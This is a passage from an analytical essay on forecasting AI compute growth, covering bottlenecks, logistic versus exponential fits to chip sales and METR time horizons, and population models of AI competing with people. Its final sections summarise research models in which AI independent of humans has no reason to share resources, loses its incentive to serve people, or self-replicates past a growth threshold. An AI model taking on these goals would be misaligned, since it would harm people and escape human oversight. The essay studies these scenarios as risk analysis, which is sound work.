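1/(1 − a + a/m)

Even if AI did its share instantly, the factor could not exceed 1/(1 − a). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
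|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini fits this pattern. Making a routine 23% faster cut training time by only 1%, so the routine must have taken about 5% of the time. Even if the routine had become instant, training would still have taken about 95% as long.

Suppose a data centre takes three months to plan and 15 months to construct. If software made planning instant, the building delay, τ, would fall from 18 months to 15. If each unit of capacity pays for two new ones, capacity would then grow by a factor of 1.74 a year instead of 1.59. This gain is useful but much smaller than the speedup in planning, because construction would still take 15 months.

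Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. The formula gives the same limit for 95% automation. Binder expects AI to learn the last tasks before production has grown that much, which would raise the limit again.

Extra workers can speed up a task that is short of labour, but they may not speed up one that simply takes time. Concrete has to harden, and a silicon wafer spends weeks or months passing through hundreds of steps. Automation could let companies build many more factories at once, even if each one still took almost as long to build. In the delay model, b would then rise much more than τ would fall.

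### If physical production can't keep up

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply the bottleneck argument to the whole economy. Kording is a neuroscientist who works on AI, and Marinescu is an economist. They divide production into a physical part, P, and an intelligence part, I, which includes any work that people or AI can do remotely. Total output is

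Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight of the physical part, not a delay, and ρ measures how easily one part can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, both parts are needed. If P stays at 1 and ρ is −1, the equation becomes the bottleneck formula, with τ as the share that AI can't speed up.

With equal weights, starting from P = I = 1, ten times as much intelligence multiplies output by 1.8. A hundred times as much multiplies it by 1.98, and no amount can double it. Better controllers can help a car factory waste less, for example, but they can't push its machines past their mechanical limits. If ρ were 0.5, intelligence could often replace physical production, and a hundredfold increase would multiply output by about 30. Kording doubts that intelligence can replace much physical production, telling Penn Today that "we kind of need actual stuff".

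The value of ρ therefore matters greatly, but the evidence for it is indirect. Kording and Marinescu take their value of ρ from studies of how easily manufacturers replace workers with equipment. Wachter and Wachter treat their result as a limiting case and call the strength of the dependence highly uncertain.

Kording and Marinescu also point to modest gains from earlier technology. Computers and communications equipment never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth. In US surveys from late 2024, generative AI saved about 1.4% of working time across all workers. The survey result is weaker evidence than the history of computers, because AI has improved a great deal since 2024. In August 2026, Binder wrote that researchers at leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code.

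In this model, intelligence plateaus when physical production (P) stays fixed. The most important objection is that AI that can control robots can increase P too. Binder makes this objection without naming Kording and Marinescu. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), published shortly before their paper, assumes that computing can eventually do all economically valuable work. In Restrepo's model, the economy automates every task that would otherwise hold back growth, and from then on output grows with computing capacity.

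Kording and Marinescu accept that better robots could make human physical labour easier to replace, but they expect slow progress. By their figures, the price of using AI for a given task halves about every six months, while the average price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. That is a decline of roughly 5% a year, and it is slowing. Davidson and Hadshar cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs recently fell by 40% a year. If that rate lasted, robots would cost a fifth as much in just over three years.

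The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Until robots can do most physical work, P grows at the speed of human construction, which can still be fast in one industry. Kording and Marinescu note that the total capital used by American businesses grew 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024, yet people have recently expanded AI computing capacity by a factor of 2.6 a year. This was possible partly because AI could draw memory, power and workers from a much larger economy. That gets harder as AI takes up more of the economy.

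### Signs that the loop is closing

A fall in the human work needed for each new unit of capacity would be better evidence that AI labour was causing the growth than fast growth alone. Investors can produce equally fast growth by hiring more people.

For data centres, a good measure is human working hours per megawatt of new power capacity. The count should include hours worked in the factories that make transformers, turbines and cooling equipment. Otherwise the figure would fall whenever builders moved work from the site to a factory, even if people still did all of it.

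Total employment would be a misleading measure of automation, because the industry could hire more people even as robots took over more of the work on each project. Binder expects the early boom to draw more people into factories, because robots would still be scarce. If builders added 1.75 times as much power capacity each year as the year before, while the human hours needed per megawatt fell by 20% a year, they would still need 40% more human hours each year.

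Construction times would show whether AI was also shortening the delay. The largest data centres now take under two years to build, and chip factories take about two years just to start production. One unusually fast project would prove little, since a builder can save months by paying overtime or using an existing building. A steady fall in construction times across many projects, including power plants, would be more convincing, especially if costs also fell.

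The number of robots last took six years to double, so a doubling time of two years would be a large change. It would matter most if many of the new robots made robots, chips or power equipment. Robots that cook or clean may earn money to pay for capacity without building any of it.

If software efficiency doubled faster each time while the number of researchers and chips stayed the same, that would show the loop closing in software. For physical production, the strictest test would be whether an industry's output kept doubling without the industry or its suppliers employing more people.

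## When does a logistic forecast mislead?

A logistic forecast needs an estimate of the carrying capacity, K. Past growth gives a poor estimate of K until growth has clearly slowed, which is often too late for the forecast to be useful. If K is also rising, even a good estimate soon goes out of date.

### Estimating K from early growth

When a logistic population is at 5% of its ceiling, it grows at 0.95r per member. If the ceiling were twice as high, it would grow at 0.975r. To tell these ceilings apart, a forecaster has to measure growth to within about 2.5% and know r, which forecasters usually estimate from the same data. A curve with no ceiling and a 5% lower r would match the 0.95r growth at that moment. The difference is much easier to see at half the ceiling, where growth is 0.5r and doubling the ceiling would raise it to 0.75r.

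Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the error by fitting about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, later gave the confidence as 95% under about the same conditions.

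The rule works only if the process is logistic. It is also somewhat circular, because nobody can know whether the data cover half of the curve without knowing K. A forecaster who underestimates K will overestimate how much of the curve is complete.

Errors can be much larger when the data are noisier. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* describes a simulation with a true ceiling of 1 and random errors of about 0.05, which are small near the ceiling but larger than the first few values. When the data stopped at the midpoint, the software couldn't find a best fit. With data up to 88% of the ceiling, estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With data up to 95%, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18, but by then there was little growth left to predict.

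Logistic forecasts also tend to be too low. Modis, who had been fitting such curves for 22 years, warns that all fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling. To compensate, Modis makes several fits that weight the data differently and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though Modis points out that this was within the expected error.

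Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) why more early data may not help. Suppose a flock grows at the full rate r until its island's pasture is half full, and only then begins to slow. Until the flock reaches 500 sheep, its growth would be identical on an island that can feed 1,000 and on one that can feed 5,000. Even with perfect daily counts up to that point, a forecaster couldn't tell which island the flock was on. Fitting an ordinary logistic curve would still produce a value for K, but that value would come from the curve's assumed shape and not from the counts.

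They also found that fitted curves tend to put the turning point close to the present. In their simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point moved forward with the forecast date until the real turning point arrived. Forecasters of peak oil have made a similar mistake for decades, predicting that world production was about to decline while it kept rising.

### A false ceiling in chip sales

AI chip sales are a real example. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since. If quarterly sales at the start of 2023 are set to 1, they were about 6 a year later and about 15 a year after that.

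A logistic curve through three equally spaced points is easy to calculate, because 1/N falls towards 1/K and each yearly fall is the same fraction of the one before:

| Start of year | Sales index | 1 ÷ index | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 1.0000 | – |
| 2024 | 6 | 0.1667 | 0.8333 |
| 2025 | 15 | 0.0667 | 0.1000 |

The second fall is 0.12 times the first. If every later fall is 0.12 times the one before, the later falls add up to 0.1 × 0.12/(1 − 0.12), or 0.0136. So 1/K is 0.0667 − 0.0136 = 0.0530, and K, the forecast ceiling, is about 19. The curve gives 18.3 for the start of 2026, but on Epoch AI's trend the index reached 37.5, about twice that ceiling.

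If the forecast uses only the last three points, 6, 15 and 37.5, the falls in 1/N are 0.1 and 0.04, a ratio of 0.4. If that ratio holds, the remaining falls add up to 0.04 × 0.4/0.6, or 0.0267, which equals 1/37.5. So 1/K is zero and there is no finite ceiling.

This exact result comes from using the rounded growth rate of 2.5 twice. If the last point were 37 instead of 37.5, the ceiling would be about 1,000. With this method, any fall in the growth factor from one year to the next produces a finite ceiling, even if the fall is only a measurement error.

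The underlying sales estimates show the same problem without rounded growth rates. The next table uses sales by Nvidia and Google, the two companies with Epoch AI estimates going back to 2023, in millions of H100-equivalents. Each row compares the same quarter in three successive years:

| Quarter | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.12 | 0.69 | 2.14 | 3.2 |
| Second | 0.24 | 0.82 | 2.52 | 14 |
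| Third | 0.39 | 1.02 | 3.17 | none |

Shifting the starting date by six months changes the forecast from a ceiling that sales had nearly reached to no ceiling. The first ceiling was almost certainly wrong. Sales were within 1% of it two quarters later, and Broadcom's shipments of Google chips alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Total sales could have stayed below 3.2 million only if Nvidia's sales had halved in a year.

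The data behind that first ceiling seemed to cover two-thirds of the curve, more than the half that Debecker and Modis require. But these estimates were less accurate than their rule assumes. For example, Epoch AI's 90% range for Nvidia's H100 sales in early 2023 was 48,000 to 67,000 chips.

Whether a logistic forecast misleads also depends on what it counts. Modis says an S-curve needs a well-defined "species" competing for a limited resource. One generation of chips fits that description better than all chips together. Nvidia's sales of the H100 and its close relative the H200 rose from 57,000 in the first quarter of 2023 to 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024, then fell to 127,000 a year later. By then Nvidia was selling 2.2 million H100-equivalents of newer Blackwell chips per quarter. An S-curve might have described total H100 sales well but forecast computing capacity very poorly.

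### How long a fixed K stays useful

Suppose a forecaster knows today's K exactly and treats it as constant. If K really doubles every T months, it will be a fraction e above the assumed value after

T × log₂(1 + e) months

With a doubling time of nine months, this gives:

| True K compared with the assumed K | Time until then |
|---|---|
| 10% higher | 5 weeks |
| 25% higher | 3 months |
| Twice as high | 9 months |
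| 10 times as high | 2.5 years |
| 16 times as high | 3 years |

As a rule of thumb, a fixed estimate of the carrying capacity K is off by 10% after about a seventh of the time the actual capacity takes to double. For AI agents, whose capacity recently grew 4.6 times in a year, that is just over three weeks. For a capacity that rises by 1% a year, it is almost ten years.

An error in the carrying capacity K matters less while the population N is far below it, because the limit hardly affects growth then. The error matters most when the population grows fast enough to fill new capacity as it opens, as AI instances can, because the error in N is then nearly as large as the error in K.

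### Where the logistic model works

The logistic model can work well inside a finished data centre, where the number of chips is fixed. Suppose a new AI model starts on 1% of a site's chips and its instances could double every week. On a logistic curve, the AI model would take about 13 weeks to reach 99%. The world's capacity would grow by about a quarter in that time, but the site's would stay the same unless engineers installed better software or more chips.

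Forecasters can also use the model for periods shorter than the building delay, because instances that start running today can't add capacity until the delay has passed. K is nearly constant for a company with no new sites about to open, but it changes for the whole world as projects that began earlier open. Forecasters can add up the scheduled capacity of those projects and use the total over time as K(t), without including feedback from N.

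If the return factor, b, stays below 1 and outside funding stops growing, capacity approaches a real ceiling of A/(1 − b). The forecaster then has to use that ceiling instead of today's capacity, which may be several times smaller.

An outer limit can also stop growth. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) gives the air speed record as an example. Each new engine technology raised the record until it stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Engineers knew roughly how fast a plane with the last type of engine could go, and no government or company wanted to pay for a faster one. An economist who understood both facts could have predicted the ceiling without fitting a curve.

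### When an exponential forecast is worse

An exponential forecast can be just as wrong in the other direction. If capacity stops growing tomorrow, a forecast that it will double every nine months will be 16 times the actual capacity after three years.

The error is easiest to spot when one part of a system is growing faster than the whole. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would pass $1 trillion a year in a little over two years. Epoch AI puts the whole industry's capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year. Even if industry spending kept growing 70% a year, Anthropic's would overtake it in less than four years. These dates are rough because computing costs and capital spending are not quite the same, but Anthropic's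 growth must slow unless the whole buildout speeds up.

People also disagree about which error does more harm. In a discussion under *All exponentials are eventually S-curves*, some argue that people who see a steep curve forget that it must end and make foolish financial decisions. Others reply that an exponential is a reasonable local model, and that a forecaster with no information about the end should not invent one. Both can be right if the forecaster states how long they expect the exponential to last.

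*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that, by default, we should expect a trend nobody understands to last about as long again as it already has. The rule gives a trend that has lasted T years a chance of s/(T + s) of ending within the next s years. If we count AI's rapid progress from 2019, T is seven years, and the chance that the progress ends within two years is 22%. But if the trend in chip sales began at the start of 2024, when growth settled at 2.5-fold, its chance of ending within two years is about 41%. Because the estimate depends heavily on when the trend began, the rule can't replace knowledge of factories, power supplies and budgets.

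### Tests for a true ceiling

When growth slows, capacity may be full but still growing, builders may have reached an outer limit, or customers may not want any more. These cases should look different:

| Evidence | Full but still growing | Outer limit on supply | Too little demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate as capacity increases | steady | falls towards zero | falls towards zero |
| Rental prices | high | high, even after years of building | falling |
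| Waiting times | long | long | short |
| Order books | growing | growing faster than deliveries | shrinking |
| Capacity under construction | grows along with installed capacity | falls behind installed capacity | falls behind, with cancelled projects |

The first test is to plot growth per member against the size of the population, N. If growth is logistic, the points fall along a straight line that reaches zero when N equals the carrying capacity, K. If K is rising exponentially and N has caught up with it, the line is level.

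Even when growth per member falls as the population rises, a logistic forecast can mislead if the decline follows a curve rather than a straight line. If K = A + bN, with A = 1,000 and b = 0.9, the true ceiling is 10,000. Growth per member is 0.47r at a population of 1,000 and 0.29r at 2,000. A forecaster who drew a straight line through those two points would correctly expect a ceiling but put it at about 3,500, roughly a third of its true value.

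High prices and long waits show that capacity is full, but not whether it will keep growing. Order books are more useful for judging growth, though buyers who fear a shortage may order the same chips from several suppliers and cancel the extras later. Orders backed by deposits or by contracts the buyer can't cancel are better evidence.

Capacity under construction is the most direct test, because it will be part of K one building delay later. If capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 a year and the delay is 18 months, projects under way must add about 3.2 times today's installed capacity. Builders often choose the chips late, so power may be easier to count. AI's power use grows by a factor of about 1.75 a year, so sites under construction should have about 1.3 times the power capacity of the sites now running. A much lower ratio would mean that growth was about to slow, unless builders had become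 faster.

### The slowdown since 2023

On the first test, the slowdown since 2023 looks like the end of a surge. Sales growth fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold and then stayed roughly level. Sales grew by 150% in the year after the index reached 15, but would have grown by only 22% if the ceiling of 19 had been real.

A forecast based on the installed stock is more misleading than one based on sales. The stock was about 1.7, 6.7 and 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and a logistic curve through these points levels off at about 48 million. The curve levels off because the stock's growth rate fell, but part of that fall is only the delayed effect of the 2023 surge in sales. The logistic curve implies that companies would add fewer than 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026, while the sales trend implies 33 million. Epoch AI's figures up to July are closer to the sales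 trend.

Prices and supply also suggest that capacity was full but growing. Chip rental prices rose in early 2026, and demand still exceeded supply in November, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that packaging and memory, rather than processors, limited production in 2025, so chipmakers could have sold more chips if they could have finished more. Those limits have since loosened for at least one supplier. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 Google chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second.

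The order books support the same conclusion, especially Anthropic's commitments of nearly $900 billion. But these commitments are weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic can pay only if its revenue keeps growing. The evidence from construction is weaker still. Projects such as Meta's Hyperion show that builders are still planning much larger sites, but not whether the total under construction is enough to sustain growth of 2.6 times a year. There is therefore good evidence that AI had not reached a ceiling by late 2026, but the evidence about 2028 is much weaker.

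### A published S-curve forecast

The best-known recent S-curve forecast about AI concerns what models can do rather than how many can run. METR, a research non-profit, measured how long skilled people take to complete various software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, which was about four minutes for GPT-4. METR found that the time horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

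*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. METR had also fitted an S-curve, and its midpoint was far in the future. Such different midpoints from much of the same data are to be expected when the data contain little information about the ceiling.

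The fitting method also matters. METR fitted its exponential trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for any model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the time horizon itself. A 10% error for a model with a 137-minute horizon then counts about 12 times as much as predicting zero for GPT-4, whose horizon was four minutes. The last few models, whose horizons had been rising in nearly a straight line, therefore largely determined the curve.

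An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. The OpenAI models released just before and after the midpoint, o3 and GPT-5, had horizons of 92 and 137 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread. If the curve passed between those two results, its ceiling was around 3 to 4.6 hours.

Newer models soon exceeded the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours by January 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher whose forecasts for 2026 looked much too cautious within weeks. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The bottom of that range is nearly twice the highest value for the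 ceiling.

On a logistic curve, percentage growth must fall from the start. The longest time horizon grew about 1.5-fold in the nearly four months between o3 and GPT-5, then 2.2-fold in about the same time to Opus 4.5, and 2.4-fold in the next ten weeks. Each measurement has a wide margin of error, but growth clearly wasn't slowing down.

Ge and colleagues had said that continued exponential growth was plausible and that their goal was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. But a version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, had a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and kept the claim that the midpoint had passed.

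Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic abilities and one for reasoning, which developers began to train explicitly in 2024. The curves have midpoints in November 2024 and June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several successive S-curves can keep growing almost exponentially until the last one levels off. This resembles Meyer and Ausubel's populations, which grow in a new pulse whenever an invention raises the limit. The forecast of a plateau after mid-2026 therefore depends on there being no third breakthrough, which can't be predicted from the earlier results.

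METR's chart can't settle the question because, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), it ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. The paper shows that equal steps on the chart are not equally hard, though it doesn't dispute the exponential trend. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The shape of a growth curve can therefore depend on the unit of measurement. METR's task set also has a ceiling, because once a model can do nearly all of the longest tasks, its measured horizon will stop rising reliably, however much the model improves.

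## What changes in models of AI displacing people?

A logistic equation with a fixed limit can give badly wrong predictions of how far one population will grow. When two populations draw on the same resource, it can also give wrong predictions of whether both survive. Several researchers now model people and AI as two such populations, and their results depend on whether AI's carrying capacity stops growing.

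### Two populations on one island

The Lotka–Volterra competition equations, named after the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, extend the logistic equation to two populations. For people and AI they are

dH/dt = r_H · H(1 − (H + aN)/K_H)

dN/dt = r_A · N(1 − (N + zH)/K_A)

H is the number of people, and K_H is the number the world could support without AI. N is the number of running AI instances, and K_A is the capacity for them. The coefficient a is the number of people who take up as much room as one instance, and z is the number of instances that take up as much room as one person.

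If carrying capacities are constant, people and AI both survive when neither can take up all of the other's capacity, that is, when aK_A is below K_H and zK_H is below K_A. If only one can, the other dies out. If both can, the one with the bigger head start usually wins.

People don't occupy chips, so z is close to zero. AI then fills its own capacity, and the human population settles at

H = K_H − aK_A

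Suppose rabbits arrive on the sheep island, and each eats a tenth as much grass as a sheep. The number of warrens limits the number of rabbits. If there are warrens for 2,000 rabbits, the number of sheep the island can support falls from 1,000 to 800 and stays there. If a farmer keeps digging warrens, the island has no room for sheep once there are 10,000 rabbits, even though each rabbit still eats a tenth as much as a sheep and a is still 0.1.

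### How long until the room runs out?

If AI capacity grows exponentially at rate g, the room left for people reaches zero when aK_A·e^(gT) = K_H, so

T = ln(K_H/(aK_A))/g

Suppose AI now takes up 0.1% of the room that people need, and its capacity grows 2.6 times a year. Then T is ln(1,000)/0.96, or about 7 years. Halving g doubles the time:

| Room AI takes up now | Years if capacity grows 2.6 times a year | Years if g is half as large (1.6 times a year) |
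|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 14.5 |
| 0.01% | 9.6 | 19.3 |
| 0.001% | 12.0 | 24.1 |

A tenfold error in the parameter *a* changes the faster date by only 2.4 years. The growth rate and any outer limit on capacity matter much more. If capacity levelled off at 100 times its present size, AI would take up 10% of the room and the displacement would stop there.

Most of the loss comes at the end. In the 0.1% example, AI takes up less than 5% of the room after four years, 31% after six and 80% after seven.

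These figures illustrate the equation and aren't forecasts. Nobody has measured a, and people would respond long before the capacity ran out, by building more of whatever was scarce or by restricting data centres. T is the date when the capacity for people reaches zero, not when the last person dies. If r_H were 0.03 per year, about the biological maximum for human growth, the population would have fallen by only about 3% by then. The decline is this slow because the equation makes the speed of any decline depend on r_H, whereas a real food shortage could kill people much faster.

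### What do people and data centres share?

If AI takes nothing that people need, a is zero and H stays at K_H however large K_A becomes. In the model, AI displaces people only by competing with them for a shared resource, so a forecaster who predicts displacement has to name that resource.

Electricity is the easiest to measure. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of an International Energy Agency (IEA) report, puts data centres' use at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. World consumption was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Data centres, including those that don't run AI, therefore used about 1.7% of the total.

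Data centres' electricity use grew 17% in 2025, while the world's grew 3%. At those rates, data centres would use all of the world's electricity in about 32 years. However, they accounted for roughly 8% of the increase in world electricity use in 2025, and the IEA expects solar power alone to add about 600 TWh in 2026, more than all data centres used in 2025.

The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity. Its November outlook puts the figure at about 1,000 TWh (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The IEA expects the electricity used by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. AI's power use has recently been multiplying by about 1.75 each year, which would make it 16 times larger over the same period if that continued. The agency expects much slower growth partly because grid connections,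 gas turbines and memory chips are scarce. A forecast of AI displacing people through its use of electricity therefore depends mainly on how long those shortages last.

Newer chips need less power for the same work, so a shrinks each year. The g in the displacement formula should therefore be the growth rate of the shared resource's use, not of capacity. With growth by a factor of 1.75 a year instead of 2.6, the 0.1% example takes about 12 years instead of 7.

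If chip efficiency kept improving 40% a year for seven years, a thousandfold expansion of computing capacity would still require about 95 times as much power as AI uses now. That would raise AI's use from 30 gigawatts to about 2,850. The whole world used an average of about 3,300 gigawatts of electricity in 2025, so AI would have to compete with households and industry for electricity unless the supply grew just as fast.

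However, the first effect of less electricity for people is higher bills rather than fewer people, and even that depends on the place. The IEA explains that a new data centre can raise prices where supply is tight, because the system needs new power stations and lines. Where there is spare supply, a large, steady customer can lower prices by making fuller use of existing equipment. So a can be positive in one region and negative in another.

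### When AI makes room for people

AI revenue can pay for power stations, medical research and farm machinery as well as chips. Suppose each instance adds room for v people. With K₀ as the human capacity without AI, the balance becomes

H = K₀ + (v − a)K_A

If v is larger than a, more AI makes room for more people. A growing K_A magnifies this benefit, just as it magnifies the harm if a is larger.

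AI's net effect on energy use can also change from a saving to an increase as AI grows. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, if energy companies and others overcome the barriers to adopting them. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the projected electricity use of data centres in 2030, though the comparison is rough because some of the savings would be in fuel rather than electricity. If data centres' electricity use kept doubling every five years while the savings stayed the same, it would exceed the savings by about 2040.

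People may not receive the extra room. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites an argument by the economics writer Noah Smith that people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, because the total amount of AI is limited. Smith makes an exception for the case where energy can be turned into computing, since it could then be profitable to starve people to make more AI. The argument that people may keep well-paid jobs therefore depends on something like a fixed K_A, the carrying capacity for AI.

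In Mohseni's own model, people and AI divide one fixed unit of resources. AI makes resources s times as productive in human hands, so people are as well off as before AI with a share of 1/s. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that would remain without human help. If the AI doesn't care about people, a division can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

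θ < 1 − x

where x is the larger of 1/s and the share that keeps up the human work AI relies on. If s is 5 and that work needs no more than a fifth of the resources, θ must be below 0.8.

If AI also doubled the total resources, people would need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before. The limit on θ could then rise to 0.9, provided that the human work also needed no more than a tenth. But if θ reached 1, AI would gain nothing by giving people any share, however large the total became. People would need AI that cared about them or some way to penalize it, and Mohseni assumes that penalizing AI becomes harder as it becomes more capable. Growth in resources therefore reduces the share AI would have to give up in a good bargain, but it doesn't give AI a reason to bargain.

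### A model in which AI needs human help

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) also examines the reasons AI might have to benefit people. Lo and Zhao define an AI instance as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so their AI population measures computing capacity in use. A lineage is a group of instances with the same inherited behaviour, such as a family of models.

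Each instance either spends all its earnings on making more instances or spends a fraction c of those earnings on providing a service to people. Serving people therefore slows AI growth in normal times. In each training cycle, however, with probability p, a shared failure, such as a fault in the lineage's common software, hits every instance at once. People can then restore instances, and they prefer those that have served them. Serving people thus works like insurance, and lineages that spend the right fraction of their earnings on it grow fastest in the long run.

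If people always recognise which instances have served them and give no other reward, the share of instances that selection favours serving people is

f = p/c − (1 − p) · (h_A/h_H)

where h_A is how well AI can restore itself and h_H is how well people can restore it. Negative values count as zero. If p is 0.02 and c is 0.1, the share is 20% when AI can't restore itself at all. It falls to zero when AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. So AI can lose its incentive to serve people while their help is still far better than its own.

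People must also reliably recognise helpful instances. With the same p and c, and no self-restoration, the incentive disappears if people direct their help correctly less than about 86% of the time.

Growth alone can have the same effect. In one version of the model, people can supply only a fixed total of restoration, so each instance gets less as the AI population grows. Suppose h_A/h_H starts at 0.01. If capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, the ratio passes the limit of about 0.2 in just over three years, even if AI gets no better at restoring itself. If capacity stopped at ten times its present size, the ratio would stop at 0.1, and selection would still favour serving people in about 10% of instances.

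Lo and Zhao's model has no ceiling on computing, so it already allows for capacity that expands itself. The number of new instances that one instance's earnings can finance in a normal cycle plays much the same role as the return factor, b. The loss of incentive is permanent only if AI can keep growing without human restoration. Revenue alone currently gives a b of roughly 0.9 to 1.7 over 18 months, so AI may not yet be able to finance such growth. People also still decide how to spend the revenue, and AI depends on them to make replacement chips even when nothing has failed.

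The effect on people is a weaker part of the model. Lo and Zhao assume that instances serving people raise human population growth and the others lower it, by more as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If the two effects are equally strong and can grow without limit, at least half of the instances must serve people for the human population to survive. In the example above, selection favours a share of at most 20%. But Lo and Zhao assume the harm rather than calculate it from land, food or energy. They acknowledge this and describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts.

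AI's dependence on people can still protect them. If AI can't restore itself at all, a falling human population leaves it more exposed to failures, and AI shrinks before it can drive people to zero. If AI can restore itself, the outcome may depend on luck. From one starting point, people did well in 52% of 1,000 simulated runs. In one successful run, five early failures held AI back while the human population grew and became better able to restore it. In an unsuccessful run with one early failure, AI grew too quickly for this to happen.

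The time scales are also a problem, because the model measures human change in generations of 25 to 30 years. Capacity that grew 2.6 times a year for 25 years would expand more than 20 billion times, so it would reach an outer limit long before one generation had passed. The model's results about unlimited growth are therefore less useful than its results about what happens before capacity reaches that limit.

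### A model in which resources never run short

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, leave people out of their growth equation. They model a population of AI systems that work together, in repeated rounds, to add more members:

τ · dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

Here τ is the length of a round, and p(N) is the probability that a joint attempt by N members succeeds. A success adds κ new members for each existing one, and the population loses a share μ of its members each round. It grows if p(N) is above μ/κ.

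Larger groups succeed more often, so there is a population size above which growth sustains itself, an example of the Allee effect:

N_crit = N₀ · [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

A group of size N₀ succeeds with probability p₀, and β measures how much extra members help. In one example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but needs a 20% success rate to grow, and β is 0.035. The threshold for growth is then about 463 members. This threshold is very sensitive to β, and halving β would raise it to about 13,000. The model doesn't show whether any real population is near its threshold.

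Crawley and Tanaka keep κ constant, which assumes that resources never run short. They note that scarcity would make κ depend on N. One simple way to include this is to multiply κ by 1 − N/K, as in the logistic equation. With the numbers from their example, no group can then grow unless K is above about 10,300, where the threshold is about 1,100 members. If K is 100,000, the threshold falls to about 480, and a group that passes it levels off at about 36,000.

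A rising K can therefore make growth possible without any improvement in the AI systems. If K started at 5,000 and grew by a factor of 2.6 each year, it would pass 10,300 in about nine months. If a test at the start of the year showed that a group of 1,500 shrank, that result might no longer hold at the end of the year.

If members also add capacity, growth may never level off. With K = 100,000 + 2N and no delay, the upper balance point in this example disappears, and any group above the threshold grows without limit. A delay in building capacity would still slow that growth.
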